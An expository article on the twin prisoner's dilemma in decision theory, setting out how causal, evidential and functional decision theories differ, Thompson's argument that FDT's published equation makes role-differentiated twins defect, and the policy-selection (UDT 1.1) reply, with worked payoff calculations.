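# Mutual defection between twins under policy-level decision theories

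## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when the outcome depends on things she does not know or control. Two agents reason in exactly the same way, and both know it. Each chooses once, in a separate room, whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a case in 1969, and it has remained in use because the leading theories of rational choice recommend opposite choices in it. In a recent variant, the two copies have different roles, and a theory that recommends cooperation in the original case seems to recommend that both defect.

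### The ordinary game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the prison story and the name. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a minor charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

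The four possible payoffs have standard names, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out. A player who defects alone gets the temptation payoff, T. Two players who both cooperate each get the reward, R. Two who both defect each get the punishment, P, and a player who cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

T > R > P > S.

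If the other player cooperates, defecting brings T and cooperating only R. If she defects, defecting brings P and cooperating only S. Defecting gives a better result whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. But the same argument applies to both players, and if both follow it, each gets P when both could have had R by cooperating.

The inequality ranks each player's four payoffs separately. A game can therefore favour one player in every matching outcome and still be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each player's payoffs follow that order.

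### The same game against a twin

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assigns numerical payoffs to the twin version of the prisoner's dilemma. The agent and her twin know that they reason alike and weigh the same considerations. They choose in separate rooms without communicating.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
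| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The dollars stand for how much each player values the outcome. If the agent felt kindness toward her twin, the amounts would already include it, so it would give her no extra reason to cooperate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent cannot affect what her twin does in the other room, so she uses the same probability p that her twin cooperates when evaluating both options. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. She therefore defects, her twin defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000.

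Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent has chosen it. An agent who follows EDT cooperates with her twin. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would expect her twin to have cooperated too, and so expect about $1,000,000. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect about $1,000.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, recommends the output of one's decision function that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output. A decision function here is a fixed rule that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. An agent who follows FDT notices that she and her twin are working through the same reasoning, so they will reach the same decision. She cooperates because both will then cooperate and she will get $1,000,000, whereas if she defected, both would defect and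 she would get $1,000.

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, and they disagree in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares use an old example in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows EDT in its usual form refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An agent who follows FDT smokes. Her twin's choice depends on the outcome of her deliberation, but whether she has the lesion does not, because the lesion is neither a copy of her nor a predictor of her.

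### Lewis and Newcomb's problem

The split between CDT and its rivals was familiar from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, claims that each prisoner already faces this choice, so the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. He redescribes defection as taking a box with a thousand dollars in it. Each prisoner then gets a million if and only if the other leaves her own thousand behind, which yields the payoffs in the table above. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the agent gets the million when someone has *predicted* that she will leave her thousand.

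Lewis then argues that this difference is inessential. The prediction does not have to come before the choice, because all that matters is that the agent cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process takes place whose result could justify one. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and watching what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

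Most fellow prisoners are poor replicas. Lewis calculated how poor they can be before the puzzle disappears, and the sum is short. Let q be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that the two of them choose alike, and let it be the same whichever way she chooses. By EDT's reckoning, cooperating is worth

q × $1,000,000

and defecting is worth

q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000.

EDT recommends cooperating once q exceeds 0.5005, while CDT still recommends defecting. At these stakes, a resemblance barely better than chance is enough for the two theories to disagree, so the conflict doesn't require perfect copies, though they make it more obvious.

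Lewis argues for consistency between the two problems. Someone who would leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem because the predictor is so reliable has the same reason to cooperate with a twin. This does not settle which choice is right, and Lewis himself favored defecting. In his view, a prisoner should take the thousand even if she is certain that the two will decide alike, because her choice does not affect whether she gets the million.

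Philosophers still dispute whether the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are strictly the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez for arguments that they differ significantly. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against Bermúdez, and Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked certain asymmetries in what the agents know. The twin case does not require the problems to be strictly the same, because when the players' choices are positively correlated, the arguments for cooperating and defecting parallel those for taking one box and taking two.

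### What depends on a decision

No signal passes between the twins' rooms, so the twin's act doesn't depend causally on the agent's reasoning. Functional decision theory (FDT) relies instead on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, so that if the function's output were different, both would behave differently.

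Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each given the sum 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on the first can be nearly sure that the second shows it too, although neither machine affects the other, because both displays depend on what the sum comes to. Ordinary causation is a special case of this kind of dependence. If a calculator in Paris had shown a different number, a scribe copying its display would have written a different number. Mere coincidence doesn't qualify. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green.

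If an FDT agent's decision function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To compare her options, she must therefore work out what would follow from something logically impossible, such as the function returning "defect" on that input. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and they count the lack as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They regard it as a technical gap, observing that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be a contradiction.

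The three theories also differ in how an agent supposes that she has chosen something. Say that a $1 bill and a $100 bill lie on a table and she may take one. She can condition on taking the $1, which means treating it as a fact she has learned and revising her other beliefs to fit. She would then infer that she probably had a good reason, such as a man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. Or she can intervene on her choice, which means setting it to the $1, cutting its links to its causes, and changing only its effects. She then has no reason to infer that there is a buyer, and concludes that taking the $1 would leave her $99 worse off than taking the $100.

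In the twin case, an agent who follows EDT conditions on her act, so her estimate of her twin's act changes with it. An agent who follows CDT intervenes on her act, which cuts its link to the reasoning that produced it, so in her model the twin's act does not change. An agent who follows FDT intervenes instead on the output of the decision function, and both acts change because both are downstream of that output. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on FDT, summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

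### What an agent has seen

So far the agent has observed only the set-up of the game. In most decisions she learns more before she chooses. Her observation history is everything she has observed up to her choice. If one doctor has read a patient's chart and blood test and another has read only the chart, they have different observation histories. They may prescribe different treatments even if they had the same training and apply the same rule of diagnosis.

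A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation history. Suppose someone will hear a forecast of either rain or sun before she leaves the house. "Umbrella if rain, no umbrella if sun" is one policy, and "umbrella either way" is another. With two forecasts and two actions, there are four policies. Choosing a policy differs from choosing an act because a policy also covers the forecast she does not hear.

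An agent who compares policies has to decide which probabilities to use. An *updateless* agent values options by the probabilities it held before an observation rather than after it. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a theory that picks the best policy by the agent's prior beliefs, whereas CDT and EDT pick the best act by the beliefs the agent holds when it chooses.

The two ways of valuing can give very different results. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case, due to Derek Parfit, in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, paying seems to be a waste of $1,000. But suppose she uses the probabilities she held in the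 desert, and the driver misjudges honest promises as often as lies. A policy of paying then has an expected loss of $10,990, mostly from the small chance that the driver mistakes an honest promise for a lie, while a policy of refusing has an expected loss of $990,000. An updateless agent still uses the probabilities from the desert after she arrives, so she pays.

The difference between choosing a policy and choosing an act is easy to miss in the standard twin dilemma, because there the two coincide. *Cheating Death in Damascus* stipulates that the twin faces the same options and "has the same state of knowledge", so the twins share one observation history and their common decision function runs on only one input. The guarantee that copies will match covers only this case, in which the same function receives the same input. Two working calculators follow the same rules of arithmetic but can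 display different answers when given different sums.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a case without that shared input. After the copying, one twin learns that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate, and the guard's payoffs are slightly better. The twins still run the same decision function, but their observation histories now differ by one fact. If the guard reasons its way to cooperation, does it still have any reason to expect the inmate to do the same?

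## The argument that twins in different roles both defect

Jack Thompson, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jackmastermind, posted *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* on 15 June 2025. He had already written a less technical version on his Substack, when he still assumed that functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) were two ways to compute the same recommendations. In the forum post, he argues that their recommendations differ when two copies of an agent learn that they have different roles. FDT as published then recommends that both copies defect, although an agent who anticipated the game would want both to cooperate.

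### The guard-inmate dilemma

The agent in Thompson's example is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice when it starts from the same state and receives the same information. Someone copies the agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. One is randomly chosen to be the guard, and the other becomes the inmate. Each learns its role, and they cannot communicate.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
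|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

It is slightly better to be the guard. A guard who defects alone gets 6, while an inmate who defects alone gets 5. The guard also gets one point more than the inmate when both cooperate and when both defect, and a guard who cooperates alone gets one point more than an inmate who cooperates alone.

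The game is still a prisoner's dilemma despite this advantage. In the order T > R > P > S, the guard's payoffs are 6, 4, 0 and −4, and the inmate's are 5, 3, −1 and −5. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore still the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. Both players still get 4 points more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

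CDT recommends that both copies defect, for the same reason as in the ordinary twin dilemma. Whether FDT recommends that both cooperate depends on the equation that defines the theory, even though the guard and the inmate run the same decision function.

### The equation that defines FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares give the definition in their equation (4):

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

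The left side has three inputs. P is the agent's probability distribution over everything she is unsure of, which in FDT includes the results of calculations. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables would change if another did. Some arrows stand for ordinary causes and others for dependence on a computation. x is the agent's observation history.

On the right side, a is an action available to the agent, V is the value of the outcome to her, and E is an expected value calculated from P. The expression after the vertical bar is what she supposes when calculating it. The operator do, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, stands for an intervention, in which the agent sets one variable and recomputes only the variables that can be reached by following the arrows out of it. argmaxₐ gives the action a with the highest expected value.

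The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice. On the left it is the action that the theory recommends. On the right it is a variable in the agent's model that represents this recommendation, and in the original its inputs are underlined to mark the difference. It isn't circular for her model to include her own decision, because she doesn't need to know the variable's value in advance. She sets it to "cooperate", works out what would follow, does the same for "defect", and compares the two.

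The graph G is an input too, and the equation works only if its arrows are right. Pearl has explained how to infer the arrows for ordinary causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has done this for dependence on computations. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Two people who accept equation (4) can therefore disagree about what it recommends if they draw different graphs of the same situation.

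### What changes when the agent observes something

The corresponding equation for CDT, which they number (3), is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( Act = a ), Obs = x )

Besides setting different variables, the two equations treat observations differently. CDT's equation conditions on "Obs = x", so the agent updates her probabilities on what she has observed. FDT's equation has no such term and uses the history x only to identify the variable she sets. If she observed history y rather than x, she would keep the same probabilities but set FDT(P, G, y) instead of FDT(P, G, x).

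Yudkowsky and Soares show how this works in the transparent Newcomb problem, a variant they credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A upon seeing both boxes full. The agent's model has one variable, FDT(full), for what the agent does on seeing box B full and another, FDT(empty), for what the agent does on seeing it empty.

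Suppose that she sees two full boxes. She then sets FDT(full), and FDT(empty) stays as it was. Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes if B were empty. If she sets FDT(full) to leaving the $1,000, the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled box B. In the remaining 1% of cases B is empty, and FDT(empty) determines what she does. The expected value is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10.

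If she sets FDT(full) to taking both boxes, B is full only when the predictor has made a mistake, and the expected value is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990.

She leaves the $1,000, whatever q is. The difference is so large because the prediction is downstream of FDT(full), so changing her choice at the full boxes changes how likely B is to be full. Her choice at an empty box isn't downstream of FDT(full), and q is the same in both sums.

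Their analysis of the smoking lesion follows the same pattern. The lesion affects whether the agent likes smoking, so their model has one function for an agent who likes it and another for an agent who doesn't. When an agent who likes smoking considers her options, she varies the output of the first function and gives the second a fixed probability. In both examples, different inputs get separate variables, and setting one variable doesn't change the other. Thompson applies this approach to the twins.

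### The guard's calculation

The guard and the inmate have the same P and G and differ only in their observation histories. FDT(guard) is the output of their shared decision function when the history includes "you are the guard", and FDT(inmate) is its output when the history includes "you are the inmate". The guard sets FDT(guard), and the inmate sets FDT(inmate).

In Thompson's graph, neither FDT(guard) nor FDT(inmate) is downstream of the other. The guard's act depends on FDT(guard), the inmate's act depends on FDT(inmate), and the payoffs depend on both acts. He defends leaving out an arrow between the two variables on the grounds that a function can, without contradiction, recommend one action to guards and another to inmates. So if the guard sets FDT(guard) to "cooperate", FDT(inmate) and the inmate's act stay the same. He allows that both variables might depend on a third computation,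 but answers that the guard's intervention would cut FDT(guard) off from that computation.

Here the difficulty of supposing something logically impossible has a practical effect. In a separate note, *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, Thompson asks what we should imagine when we suppose that FDT recommends something it doesn't. We could imagine an entirely different procedure, or the same function with a different output for one input. His graph for the twins fits the second option. The guard imagines a function that returns something else for guards and is otherwise unchanged.

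On this graph, the calculation is short. Let q be the guard's probability that the inmate cooperates. It is the same whichever option the guard considers, because nothing the guard sets can reach the inmate's choice. The argument also requires the guard to count only the guard's payoffs, a point on which the published equations are ambiguous. Cooperating is then worth

q × 4 + (1 − q) × (−4) = 8q − 4,

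and defecting is worth

q × 6 + (1 − q) × 0 = 6q.

Defecting therefore gains

6q − (8q − 4) = 4 − 2q.

Because q is a probability, this gain is always between 2 and 4 points, so the guard defects no matter how likely it thinks the inmate is to cooperate.

Let r be the inmate's probability that the guard cooperates. For the inmate, cooperating is worth 3r − 5(1 − r) = 8r − 5, and defecting is worth 5r − (1 − r) = 6r − 1. The gain from defecting is 4 − 2r, so the inmate defects as well. This is the same expression as before because the guard's extra point raises both of the guard's options equally. The guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them 4 and 3.

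An agent who followed CDT would do the same calculation. The twins know that they reason alike, but each can use this only to estimate the other's choice. A guard who has worked through the argument will expect the inmate to do the same, and will put q close to 0. Defecting then gains almost the full 4 points. If the inmate's act were downstream of the variable that the guard sets, the guard would compare 4 points for mutual cooperation with 0 for mutual defection, and would cooperate. In equation (4), the guard-inmate dilemma differs from the ordinary twin dilemma only in lacking this dependence.

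Under Thompson's graph, defection dominates even by FDT's own definition of dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the usual argument that defection dominates cooperation, because it requires imagining that the agent's act changes while the output of her decision function stays the same. They instead say that one action dominates another if, holding all the relevant subjunctive dependencies constant, switching the function's output to it is sometimes better and never worse. In the ordinary twin dilemma, switching the output to "defect" changes both acts, so defection does not dominate. But Thompson's graph has no dependence between the twins' outputs, so switching FDT(guard) to "defect" makes the guard better off whatever the inmate does.

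### Choosing for everyone with the same history

This result may look surprising, because people often describe FDT as choosing for all the copies of an agent at once. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, which supported the original research on FDT, says that the theory picks whichever output would turn out best, taking every copy of the algorithm into account, and that two agents who know they both follow FDT will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The guard and the inmate are two instances of one algorithm, so on a natural reading of this description, they ought to cooperate.

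Equation (4) is narrower because the agent sets only her algorithm's output on one particular input. An instance of the algorithm that receives a different input has a different variable. When the guard works out which output is best, it therefore considers the effects of its output only where the algorithm receives the guard's observation history.

FDT still treats more as depending on an agent's choice than CDT does. Suppose someone makes a hundred pairs of copies, and all the guards learn exactly the same things. A guard who follows CDT considers only what its own body will do. A guard who follows FDT treats its choice as settling what all hundred guards do, and also accounts for any predictor who has simulated a guard. If the guards played a prisoner's dilemma among themselves, FDT would recommend cooperating.

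So equation (4) is a policy-level rule only in a limited sense. A policy for this game has two entries, one for the guard and one for the inmate. The guard chooses the first entry for every agent that could have the guard's history, and takes the second as given. The inmate does the reverse. Neither twin compares complete policies, so neither considers cooperating in both roles, which would make both of them better off. In this report, this way of deciding is called choice per observation.

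### Why the guard's extra point doesn't matter

The derivation does not depend on the asymmetry in the payoffs, although Thompson presents the problem as one about asymmetric games. Suppose both twins have the inmate's payoffs, which are 3 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and −5 for cooperating alone. Suppose also that they have no roles, but one learns it is in cell 1 and the other that it is in cell 2. Their observation histories still differ, so the model still has two variables, FDT(cell 1) and FDT(cell 2). If neither is downstream of the other, each twin still gains 4 − 2q by defecting.

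The argument depends on the difference between the twins' histories, and almost any difference would be enough. Two copies who wake up in rooms with different wallpaper, or who hear different noises from the corridor, already have different histories. If each history has its own variable, unconnected to the others, twins following equation (4) would cooperate only when their observations matched in every detail. The ordinary twin dilemma meets this condition by stipulation, but physical copies of an agent would rarely meet it for long.

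The equation has no step that removes irrelevant details, such as the wallpaper, from x before the agent decides which variable to set, though a sensible agent would perhaps ignore them. A defender of FDT would have to add such a step or add something to the graph that connects the variables for similar histories. The extra point may make the first repair look less attractive, since a role that affects an agent's payoffs is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a cell number is.

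*stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, another LessWrong post, makes the related complaint that the 2017 paper's approach would yield a theory that reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself, down to the source code. If Thompson's graph is right, the theory can fail to cooperate even with those copies. The guard and the inmate share all their source code, but they defect because of a single fact that each has learned since the copying.

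### Whether FDT endorses its own use

Mutual defection between twins is awkward for FDT because of a standard that Yudkowsky and Soares use against its rivals. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they argue that CDT does not. A bad outcome for both players is not by itself an objection to a decision theory. Defenders of CDT accept that twins will both defect and say that the players were in an unfortunate situation.

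In Newcomb's problem, CDT advises an agent to commit in advance to acting against CDT. Suppose that, before the predictor makes a prediction, someone offers a CDT agent a binding commitment to take only the opaque box. The agent accepts, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. Without the offer, she takes both boxes. Some causal decision theorists accept this result and hold that a rational agent's advice can change over time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory that advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. FDT is supposed to do better, because an agent who follows it already acts as she would ideally have committed herself to act, so she needs no commitments.

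Thompson argues that in the guard-inmate dilemma, equation (4) recommends adopting a rule to cooperate in either role if it is applied before the copying. At that point there is one agent with one observation history. Suppose this agent could adopt a fixed rule that both copies would inherit. Both copies' later acts would then result from the decision to adopt it. With the rule, the guard gets 4 and the inmate 3. Without it, both copies follow equation (4) and defect, so the guard gets 0 and the inmate −1. The rule gains the agent 4 points in either role, however likely it is to become the guard. If agents who have no such rule apply equation (4) after the copying, it recommends defection.

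A CDT agent is in the same position before the prediction. In both cases, one decision can at first affect everything that matters, but the theory later treats part of what matters as beyond the decision's influence. For CDT this change comes when the predictor makes her prediction, and for FDT, on Thompson's graph, it comes when the twins learn their roles. Thompson concludes that either FDT fails to endorse the winning strategy or it fails to endorse itself.

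The payoffs also count against a second claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that FDT agents never expect to be worse off for learning something. They contrast this with EDT, whose followers would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem to avoid seeing whether box B is full. If neither twin learns its role, both have the same observation history, one variable governs both acts, and equation (4) recommends that they cooperate. If each is equally likely to be the guard, a twin can then expect 3.5 points. If both learn their roles, they defect, and the expectation before they learn them is −0.5. An agent who knew it was about to enter the game would therefore give up almost 4 points to keep both of its copies ignorant of their roles. Blindfolding only one of them wouldn't help, because their histories would still differ.

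Thompson originally concluded that UDT, or something like it, should be the optimal theory for an AI that can modify itself, and that FDT should not be. A commenter called Menotim then pointed out a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies. Thompson replied that this seemed to solve the problem and that he should have read more carefully. He was still a little disappointed that they had not built the paper on that version, given how important the distinction is. He corrected the post, and its introduction now says that the argument applies to FDT as the paper formulates it, and not necessarily to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

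## The reply that agents should choose whole policies

In footnote 7 of their paper, which Menotim pointed out, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent following their preferred version of FDT picks the best policy rather than the best action. They add that this changes the recommendation in certain dilemmas with several agents, but in none that their paper discusses. The guard-inmate dilemma has two agents and does not appear in the paper. A defender of FDT can therefore answer that equation (4) is a simplification, and that Thompson applied it to a case Yudkowsky and Soares did not write it for.

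The method in the footnote is policy selection. An agent first chooses a complete policy, then takes the action that the policy assigns to the observation it has made.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, choosing a whole policy and choosing an action for each observation lead to the same best policy, which illustrates why the difference could stay in a footnote. The agent may see box B full or empty and can take one box or both, so there are four policies. The best is to leave the $1,000 if B is full and take both boxes if B is empty, which has an expected value of $990,010. Leaving the $1,000 in either case is worth $990,000. The two policies of taking both boxes when B is full are worth $11,000 and $10,010. Choosing per observation also selects the best policy because leaving the $1,000 at a full box is better whatever the agent would do at an empty one, and taking both at an empty box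 is better whatever she would do at a full one. The two methods can select different policies when the best action for one observation depends on the action for another.

Menotim concluded in the exchange under *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* that mutual defection is a problem for the simpler versions of both FDT and UDT, and that the same modification solves it in both. Thompson had already noted in his post that the problem resembled one in an early version of UDT.

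### Updateless decision theory in 2009

The solution is older than FDT. Wei Dai described the first version of UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. Yudkowsky had not yet published timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, and Dai doubted he would do so soon, so Dai tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own.

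Dai imagines an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. The algorithm has preferences about how certain programs run, and Dai treats the physical universe as one such program, with S running inside it. When S receives X, it finds every place where these programs call it with that input. It then works out how the programs would run for each possible output and returns the output with the best results. S often can't be certain what would follow from an output, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities. He acknowledged that how to build one was an open problem.

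S never updates its probabilities on X. Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, in which an agent starts with $100 and a predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent who pays ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who refuses ends up with $100 either way. S pays on heads, whereas an agent who had updated on seeing heads would keep her $100.

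Only one observation matters in this example, because the agent has nothing to decide on tails. Choosing the best output for "heads" is therefore equivalent to choosing the best policy. Dai's second example, about predicting the colors of balls drawn from an urn, has many possible observations, and he already suggests searching over policies there as a shortcut. S could generate random functions from histories to predictions, score each function as a whole, and keep a good one. But he defines the algorithm only as finding the best output for the input received.

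Dai returned to this gap in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He had often described his theory as if it optimized the whole function from inputs to outputs. He had assumed that optimizing each output separately would achieve this, since the algorithm accounts for the logical correlations between its own instances, but he then found an apparent counterexample.

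### Two copies with different numbers

An agent has been copied, and one copy learns that it is number 1 while the other learns that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. They get $20 between them if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, the copies have no conflict of interest.

Suppose copy 1 chooses per observation. It needs to know what copy 2 would do if copy 1 chose A and if copy 1 chose B. Suppose it believes that its choice has no bearing on copy 2's, and let q be the probability that copy 2 chooses B. Then choosing A is worth 20q dollars and choosing B is worth 20(1 − q) dollars. The game is unchanged if the letters are swapped, so copy 1 has no reason to set q to anything other than one half, and both options are worth $10.

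Copy 1 might instead reason that they are copies and will choose alike. Then A and B are both worth nothing. Or it might suppose that they will somehow choose differently, in which case A and B are both worth $20. The options are equally good under each assumption, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer either, and neither does copy 2.

Breaking the tie doesn't solve the problem. If both copies pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, both choose A and get nothing. If each tosses a coin, they succeed half the time. A rule such as "A for number 1, B for number 2" would work, but that is a complete policy, and an agent who chooses separately for each observation never compares complete policies.

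With policy selection, the copies compare four options. Choosing A under both numbers or B under both is worth $0. "A for number 1, B for number 2" and its reverse are each worth $20. Two policies still tie for best, but now both copies are breaking the same tie. If both take the tied policy that comes first alphabetically, they choose "A for number 1, B for number 2". Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they get the $20.

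The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* has an example in which choice per observation does give a recommendation, but possibly a bad one. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks her to choose between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have said had the coin landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two answers differ. Let p be the probability that she would have asked for $20 in that other case. Asking for $20 is worth 20p dollars and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − p), so she asks for $10 whenever p is below one third. An agent who expects herself to say $10 on tails will therefore say $10 on heads, and vice versa, so her expectations are accurate but she gets $10 instead of $20. Policy selection avoids this, since asking for $20 on both sides is worth more than any other policy.

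### The formulas for UDT 1.0 and 1.1

Dai's 2009 algorithm is now called UDT 1.0, and the version that selects policies is called UDT 1.1. McAllister (2011) gives a formula for UDT 1.1 in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The two versions are as follows, in matching notation.

| | UDT 1.0 | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agent compares** | Outputs Y for the input X | Functions f from all inputs to outputs |
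| **How it values an option** | Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E) | Σ M(f, E) × U(E) |
| **What it returns** | The Y with the highest value | f\*(X), where f\* is the f with the highest value |

E is an execution history, a complete account of how the programs the agent cares about might run. U(E) is how much the agent values that history, and Σ means that the agent adds up the terms for all possible histories. M is Dai's mathematical intuition. In UDT 1.0, M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In UDT 1.1, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements the policy f, a function that fixes the algorithm's output on every input.

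UDT 1.0 can't calculate any expected utilities until it receives the input X, whereas UDT 1.1 finds f\* first and then uses X only to look up which action to take. McAllister notes that UDT 1.1 can do all its expected-utility calculations before it receives any input, and never has to repeat them if it stores f\*.

The change also makes the mathematical intuition's task easier. In the numbered-copies game, M(1, A, E) depends on what copy 2 would do if copy 1 chose A, and the argument above did not produce a good answer to that question. But once f is "A for number 1, B for number 2", both copies' choices can be read directly from f.

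UDT 1.0 can also win this game if its mathematical intuition links A to success and B to failure for copy 1, and does the reverse for copy 2. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they get the $20. The formula for UDT 1.0 permits such an intuition, but the opposite set of probabilities would work equally well, and nothing in the game favors one set over the other. Whoever builds the agent would have to pick one and would thereby choose the agent's policy, whereas a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its policy itself.

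FDT and UDT also differ in how an agent should suppose that its decision function returns a different output. *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs and would prefer to use conditioning. This supports Menotim's point that the problem isn't peculiar to FDT. An agent can use either intervention or conditioning to evaluate single actions or whole policies. According to Thompson, Dai had also suggested that timeless decision theory might share UDT 1.0's bug. That was seven years before the FDT paper appeared with its equation for single actions.

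### Applying policy selection to the twins

Before the copying, the agent in the guard-inmate dilemma can list four policies. It doesn't know which role it will have, and each is equally likely, so it averages the guard's payoff and the inmate's.

| Policy | Guard's payoff | Inmate's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate as guard, defect as inmate | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
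| Defect as guard, cooperate as inmate | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating in both roles is best by 3 points. If the agent uses policy selection and still judges policies by these averages after it is copied, both twins follow this policy and cooperate. But a guard who selected a policy by the guard's payoff alone would prefer the third one, in which the guard defects and the inmate cooperates.

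In his reply to Menotim, Thompson sketched how FDT's graph would include a new variable for the policy, upstream of every individual FDT decision. Its possible values would be all the combinations of those decisions. The agent would set this variable and calculate expected values without updating on its observations. In the guard-inmate dilemma, the policy variable has the four values in the table. One arrow runs from it to FDT(guard) and another to FDT(inmate), and each of these outputs is the policy's entry for that role.

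Yudkowsky and Soares do not write out an equation for their preferred version. The smallest change to equation (4) that would fit their footnote is

π\* = argmax_π E( V | do( Policy = π ) ),

after which the agent takes the action π\*(x). Here π stands for a policy, and "Policy" is the new variable. The observation history x no longer determines which variable the agent sets. It only determines which entry of the chosen policy the agent carries out.

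Once the policy variable is in the graph, the guard also has to intervene on that variable, because setting FDT(guard) directly would cut the arrow into FDT(guard). If the guard sets the policy variable to "cooperate in both roles", both twins' outputs change, even though no arrow connects one output to the other.

Policy selection still allows policies that treat guards and inmates differently, and the table includes two of them. The agent rejects both because their average payoff is lower than that of cooperating in both roles.

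Setting their roles aside also restores the input the twins shared before they learned those roles. Each works through the same table from the same starting point, like two calculators working on the same sum.

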